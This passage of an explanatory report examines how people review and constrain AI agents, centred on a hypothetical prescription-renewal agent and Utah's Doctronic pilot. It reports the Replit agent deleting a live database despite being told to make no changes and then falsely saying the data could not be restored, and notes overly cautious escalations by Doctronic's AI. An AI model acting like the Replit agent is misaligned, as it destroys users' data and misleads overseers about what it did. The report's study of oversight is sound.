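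Feedback may help more. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made about as many checks as before but targeted them better. Practice with the tasks could explain part of the improvement. A hospital could give similar feedback by adding known errors to the pharmacists' queue and telling them afterwards which ones they missed, provided the software never sends those orders.

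### Better displays and visible confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface to make errors easier to find. It listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, contradicted or unknown, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve people each judged eight finished web tasks, half with the new interface and half with the agent's ordinary record of actions.

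Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two correct judgments out of 48 per interface. The reported figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results under both interfaces. The gain came entirely from correct results, two of which they rejected under the old interface and none under the new one. With the new interface, participants who spotted an error took less time, 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but those who accepted a wrong result were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

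An earlier round of the project suggests one cause. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. They rejected only 39% of the wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's actions, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays and the round again had twelve participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The metformin run would look fine in a flowchart, but listing the assumption "uses a kidney test from eighteen months ago" would expose the problem.

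*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether it helps to show reviewers the confidence scores themselves. The study randomly assigned 192 people to four versions of a medical question-answering system. One version showed no uncertainty, and the others showed a single score for the whole answer, a score for each part of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everyone saw the same eight answers, half of them wrong, and could search the web.

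None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading on words made people agree with the system more often. The other two displays didn't, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Scores on the reasoning also led people to check less themselves, which is worrying for a hospital that wants pharmacists to open the laboratory record.

The study used laypeople, difficult questions and single answers, so pharmacists reviewing renewals could respond differently. The scores were also ordinary ones from GPT-4o-mini. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers for the quality of their scores, and good scores might have worked better. The result is still a fair warning for a hospital that displays the kind of confidence models usually report.

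### The load on reviewers

Reviewing an agent's work takes extra effort even when the agent has done the task. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured people's workload as they tried to understand code with and without an AI assistant. The assistant increased their workload for both short and long code and at every level of experience. The increase was about as large for simple code as for more complex code. The proposed explanation is that people still have to understand the code and now also have to check the assistant's explanation against their own understanding.

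Supervising several agents may be even harder. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people each ran three web tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. In six of the runs about aquarium passes, the agent had estimated a price it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the study can't show how much divided attention contributed to the errors.

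A monitor can reduce reviewers' workload by choosing which cases they see. Suppose 50 of 1,000 renewals are wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. Pharmacists then receive 40 wrong renewals and 95 correct ones. If they reject 54% of the wrong renewals they see, as participants did with either interface in the web study, they stop about 22 of the 50 errors. Reviewing all 1,000 at the same rejection rate would stop 27 but require more than seven times as many reviews, and the rate would probably fall as the queue grew.

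In this example, a perfect monitor would raise the number of errors stopped from 22 to only 27. With the hospital's current monitor, reviewers who found 90% of the errors in the flagged cases would stop 36. Telling the pharmacist what to check may therefore help more than improving the risk score. When the coding agent's work failed visibly, participants saw a comment that named the problem, and they readily identified the fault. Similarly, a flag on the metformin renewal that gives the date of the kidney test would direct the pharmacist to the problem, whereas a risk score of 0.7 would leave them to search for it.

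## Observations of agents at work in medicine and other sectors

Organizations that already use agents keep runs short, restrict what the agent can change and have people check the results. They rarely wait for a reliable confidence score. The best records of this practice come from programming and office work, where errors are usually easier to find and undo than in medicine.

### How long agents work alone

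Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers whole sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, and then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Anthropic suggests that users also came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious tasks.

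Experienced users approved fewer actions in advance but stepped in more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that users stop approving every step as they gain experience, and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The data also don't show whether experienced users interrupted the runs that needed it.

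The agent often stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. When people interrupted the agent, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Anthropic interprets this pattern as a sign of some calibration but acknowledges that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments.

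Of the tool calls made by the customers' agents, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A language model classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the true share involving a person is probably below 73%. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

Anthropic couldn't link its customers' calls into runs, so the 0.8% is a share of individual actions. If every run had 20 calls, the share of runs with an irreversible action could be from 0.8%, if the runs with irreversible actions contained nothing else, to 16%, if each irreversible action was in a different run. A prescription renewal would nearly always include an irreversible action, since it ends with an order that the patient may act on within hours.

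### How organizations check the work

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or pilot use. Among the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

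Only 31 respondents described how they evaluate outputs. Of these, 74% relied on people, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined methods. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share relying on people could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 57% to 86%, and these respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and events. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

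Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed gave their agent a fixed workflow. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the order. Other teams limited their agent to reading data, tested its changes in a separate copy of the system, or gave it the same access rights as the employee it was helping.

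None of the interviewed teams that used a judge model relied on it alone. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts checked the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. This is selective prediction with an audit of the accepted cases, which can reveal confident mistakes that score above the threshold.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons of two versions in real use. A programming team can run tests within minutes, but the insurance team often learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Similarly, practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) wanted automated evaluation that would work at scale but still depended heavily on human judgment. Eleven of them described attempts to turn informal checks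 into reusable tools.

Model updates also call for caution, because a newer model can break a workflow that people had adjusted to the old model's behavior. Some teams keep old models running alongside new ones for this reason. A hospital might have to do the same, at least until it has retested the renewal agent.

### Two failures and the missing checks

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. The ban on changes was only an instruction to the model, and the agent still had the access rights to delete the database. Replit's chief executive then announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, a barrier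 that works however confident the agent is.

A much older failure in finance shows what can happen when software checks single actions and nothing checks their total. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital was running new code on only seven of eight servers because its staff had failed to install it on the eighth. On that server, incoming orders activated an old function that no longer tracked how many shares it had bought or sold. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

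Knight's system was an ordinary program, not an AI agent, but it failed in a way that an agent could. Each order looked normal, but the full sequence was far from what customers had requested. A limit on the firm's total position, or a comparison of trades with requests, could have stopped it. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but these were not designed as alarms and staff generally didn't read them. A comparable check for the renewal agent would add up the tablets a patient can collect from all active prescriptions, and someone would have to be responsible for responding when the total is too high.

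### From single outputs to clinical pathways

Guidance for clinicians has mostly been about single AI outputs. *Understanding Healthcare Workers' Confidence in AI* (2022), by the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England, covers how clinicians can reach an appropriate level of confidence in AI-derived information when making decisions about a patient. A clinician might, for example, combine an AI's reading of a scan with the examination, the history and the patient's wishes, whereas the renewal agent does much of this combining itself.

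Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that evaluation must expand from the individual model to the whole system, including its data, its tools and the clinicians who work with it. Their requirements for agents include limited permissions, audit trails, ways to recover from errors, and escalation to people.

Very little research on clinical agents comes close to this. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) listed 29 agents and graded the evidence for each.

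| Tier | Evidence required | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No peer-reviewed evaluation | 20 |
| E1 | Early observation or simulation, without effects on patients' outcomes | 9 |
| E2 | Prospective study of effects on care, with a comparison but no randomization | 0 |
| E3 | Randomized or similar trial with outcomes that matter to patients | 0 |

Even in the second tier, the listed evidence for three of the nine agents comes from vendors or the press. Many of the 29 agents handle administrative work such as scheduling and billing, where a mistake is less likely to injure anyone.

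One of the agents, a surgical robot assistant, shows the risk of relying on simulation. It handed over a needle successfully in 90% of simulated attempts but only 50% of early physical ones. The simpler task of lifting the needle succeeded every time in both settings, so testing that step alone would not have revealed the problem.

In *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to December 2025 and found 43 studies of agents that plan, use tools and correct themselves. Most took place in simulations or laboratories, and few were clinical pilots or real deployments. The studies mainly measured efficiency and diagnostic accuracy. Few measured clinical outcomes or safety, so most can't show whether harm is rare.

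Some of these systems make their intermediate steps visible. DeepRare, which ranks possible rare diseases, traces its reasoning to its sources. Xu and colleagues cite a review of 50 complex cases in which clinicians' agreement on the validity and traceability of DeepRare's output was 95.2%. MEDIC, which writes directions for taking medicines, has fixed rules that stop a suggestion when its details conflict. These features would help someone investigate a wrong prescription, but they don't measure how often a faulty step reaches a patient.

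The two reviews overlap, so they aren't fully independent. But both found the same gap, even though one includes commercial products with no published research and the other covers only studies that met a strict definition of an agent.

### Utah's review stages

The closest real counterpart to the renewal agent is the Doctronic pilot. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the company and the state signed in October 2025, describes the whole renewal process. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription label or the pill bottle. The AI compares the details with pharmacy records and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks the patient about the drug's effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses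 and laboratory tests, and either approves the renewal or escalates it.

Human review loosens in three stages. A second Utah pilot, with the company Legion, uses the same design for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce has published the pilot's pass marks.

| Stage | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it | The same for the first 250 requests, with more than 98% agreement required |
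| 2 | Physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards | The same for the next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement required |
| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review a random sample each month |

Press reports describe Doctronic's stages differently. For instance, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the first stage as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be a much larger test.

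Doctronic's reviewers assess the final decision as well as the medication history, the screening for interactions, the questions about symptoms and the clinical reasoning. The company also has to log every decision point. In principle, this evaluation is better than those in most of the published research, because it covers both the result and how the agent reached it.

The agreement lists how often Doctronic's decisions match physicians' as a benchmark but doesn't say how high the rate must be. Legion passes its first test if physicians disagree with it on at most 4 of the first 250 requests, and its second if they disagree on at most 9 of the next 1,000. If physicians would disagree with 2% of an agent's decisions, it would pass the first test about 44% of the time but the second less than 1% of the time. The second test is therefore much stricter, but an agent that fails it has already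 issued prescriptions without prior review.

The third stage would be slow to detect occasional errors. Suppose 5 of 1,000 renewals in a month are wrong. A random 5% sample has a 23% chance of including at least one error, and a 10% sample has a 41% chance. The chance of detecting an error is lower if the physician sometimes fails to recognize one.

Both pilots have rules for stopping a single renewal. Doctronic's AI must escalate cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or fall outside its guidelines, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. Legion's AI must escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy. These triggers don't depend on a general confidence score, although the AI still has to recognize the condition.

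The rules for stopping the Doctronic pilot itself are less exact. Either the state or the company can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and it becomes void if the company breaks its obligations and can't offer an adequate plan to fix the breach. But no number of errors automatically triggers a pause. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

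### The first five months

Utah published early results in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious. So of every 100 requests, physicians immediately approved about 66 recommended renewals and wanted more information about 6, while the AI escalated about 19 appropriately and 9 unnecessarily.

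When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician reviewed only renewals that the first hadn't approved. A second physician might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved. Doctronic would have missed Legion's 98% pass mark by either count, although the two pilots cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

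The 91% is also well below the 99.2% that the company presented before the pilot. That figure came from its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations and measured how often the AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians. The results don't contradict each other, because choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from renewing an old prescription. For the same reason, a hospital should be careful about using results from one medical task to predict another.

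The missing information was sometimes the kind the metformin patient lacks. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives confirmatory laboratory results as an example of what the physicians asked for. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so a gap counted against the AI only if they noticed it. Controlled studies of reviewers suggest that they would miss some gaps.

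The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review. In an earlier update, after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents and said the disagreements examined by then carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

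Seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in the first stage. Doctronic's co-CEO, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, given how many escalations were overly cautious. That might help patients, but the 91% figure would then apply to an earlier version of the system. TechTarget cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns of a similar problem called scope creep, in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without the scrutiny it initially received.

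### What a renewal agent can't observe

Some limits of medical agents would remain even if the model reasoned perfectly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out in its May memorandum that a patient's history over time matters most in chronic disease. Whether a dose is still right can depend on changes in kidney function, blood pressure or mood, which neither a pharmacy record nor a single conversation with an AI reliably captures. An urgent-care physician may also lack the patient's history but, unlike a text-based agent, can examine the patient and observe how they behave.

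According to the memorandum, Doctronic's drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list attached to the signed agreement includes metformin. The memorandum itself names metformin as a drug for which a recent kidney value matters. The pilot's AI is supposed to ask whether the patient has had the appropriate tests, and it escalates some cases because they need new laboratory work. But if it has no access to the full health record, it depends on what the patient remembers.

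The state responds that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. A clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review of recent tests, and pharmacists in most US states can issue emergency refills based on the dispensing history alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so for some patients the alternative to the AI may be no renewal. The memorandum also cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medication as prescribed.

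This comparison only partly answers the objection, because the memorandum concedes that pharmacists and urgent-care physicians have other sources of information, such as a face-to-face conversation or a long acquaintance with the patient. The agent is also limited by the records it can access, so a better connection to health records would reduce the problem. The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, but didn't make either a condition of renewal.

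The Office proposed stricter rules for certain drugs. Doctronic would remove the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from its list. Patients on any of three drugs that prevent blood clots would have to answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory values on file. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would need a basic blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. The Office didn't propose a similar rule for metformin.

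### Crash rates as a precedent

Self-driving cars required a similar change in measurement. A developer can test how often the car's software recognizes a pedestrian, but passengers and regulators also want to know how often the car crashes. The number of crashes per mile reflects failures of perception, planning and braking, and failures that arise only when these parts interact.

Estimating such rates takes a lot of data. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their calculation applies the rule of three to miles instead of runs. Less severe crashes are more common, so they can provide evidence sooner.

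Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The comparison is Waymo's own and covers only the places where it operates, but it measures actual crashes, regardless of the car's internal confidence.

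The equivalent measure for prescription renewals is injuries per 10,000 renewals, but these injuries are harder to count than crashes. A crash is usually visible at once and often leads to a police report, whereas harm from a wrong dose may appear late and go unreported. The Utah agreement requires Doctronic to report only the adverse outcomes it learns of. A fair comparison would require following a defined group of Doctronic's patients and a similar group whose renewals came from physicians.

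Agreement with physicians can't replace this measure, since a physician may make the same mistake as the agent. And an agent that orders a test the physician wouldn't have ordered might be safer.

### Assurance arguments and levels

No single measurement covers all these risks, so engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, also called a safety case. It starts with a claim about the whole system, divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. In the English NHS, the standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 already require the makers of health software and the organizations that deploy it to record hazards and write a clinical safety case.

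For the renewal agent, the main claim might be that unreviewed metformin renewals harm patients no more often than ordinary renewals do. Four smaller claims could support it:

- The ordering software blocks any renewal without a recent kidney test.
- The agent follows the rest of the procedure correctly.
- Pharmacists catch some of the remaining errors.
- Follow-up of patients would reveal an increase in harm.

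Tests of the software could support the first claim, physicians' reviews could support the second, and tests that add known errors to the pharmacists' queue could support the third. Writing the argument down also helps reviewers find shared weaknesses. For example, a wrong date in the laboratory's records could cause errors by the software, the agent and the pharmacist, so someone would have to check those dates against another source.

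Graded assurance levels determine how strong the evidence must be. The industrial standard IEC 61508 has four. For a safety function that is needed only occasionally, the lowest level requires it to fail fewer than 1 in 10 times it is needed, and the highest fewer than 1 in 10,000. Showing that a complete AI agent meets the highest level would take tens of thousands of runs without a failure, but a check that enforces a fixed maximum dose is simple enough for engineers to analyze and test thoroughly. A hospital could therefore use simple software to prevent the most dangerous errors and accept weaker evidence for how the agent words a message.

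The standard IEC 62304 sorts medical software into three classes by possible harm. Software that could contribute to death or serious injury falls into the highest class and needs the most thorough development and testing. A renewal agent could easily belong there, while an appointment scheduler might not. Utah's stages add a different kind of grading, in which the agent gains freedom as evidence accumulates.

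Existing rules address parts of this problem. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including AI in many medical devices, to log events automatically, allow human oversight and shutdown, and state their accuracy. These duties had not taken effect for medical devices by late 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI devices seek advance approval for planned changes if they explain how they will test those changes, which could limit scope creep. Neither set of rules limits how often a complete multi-step run may fail.

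The Utah pilot operates partly outside these systems. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The agreement waives only certain state rules and leaves federal law in place. The detailed requirements for this multi-step system therefore come mainly from a contract between Utah and one company.

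That contract also preserves injured patients' right to sue. But in May 2026, the Office found that Doctronic's general terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Doctronic would then bear more of the cost of its AI's mistakes and so have a stronger reason to look for them.
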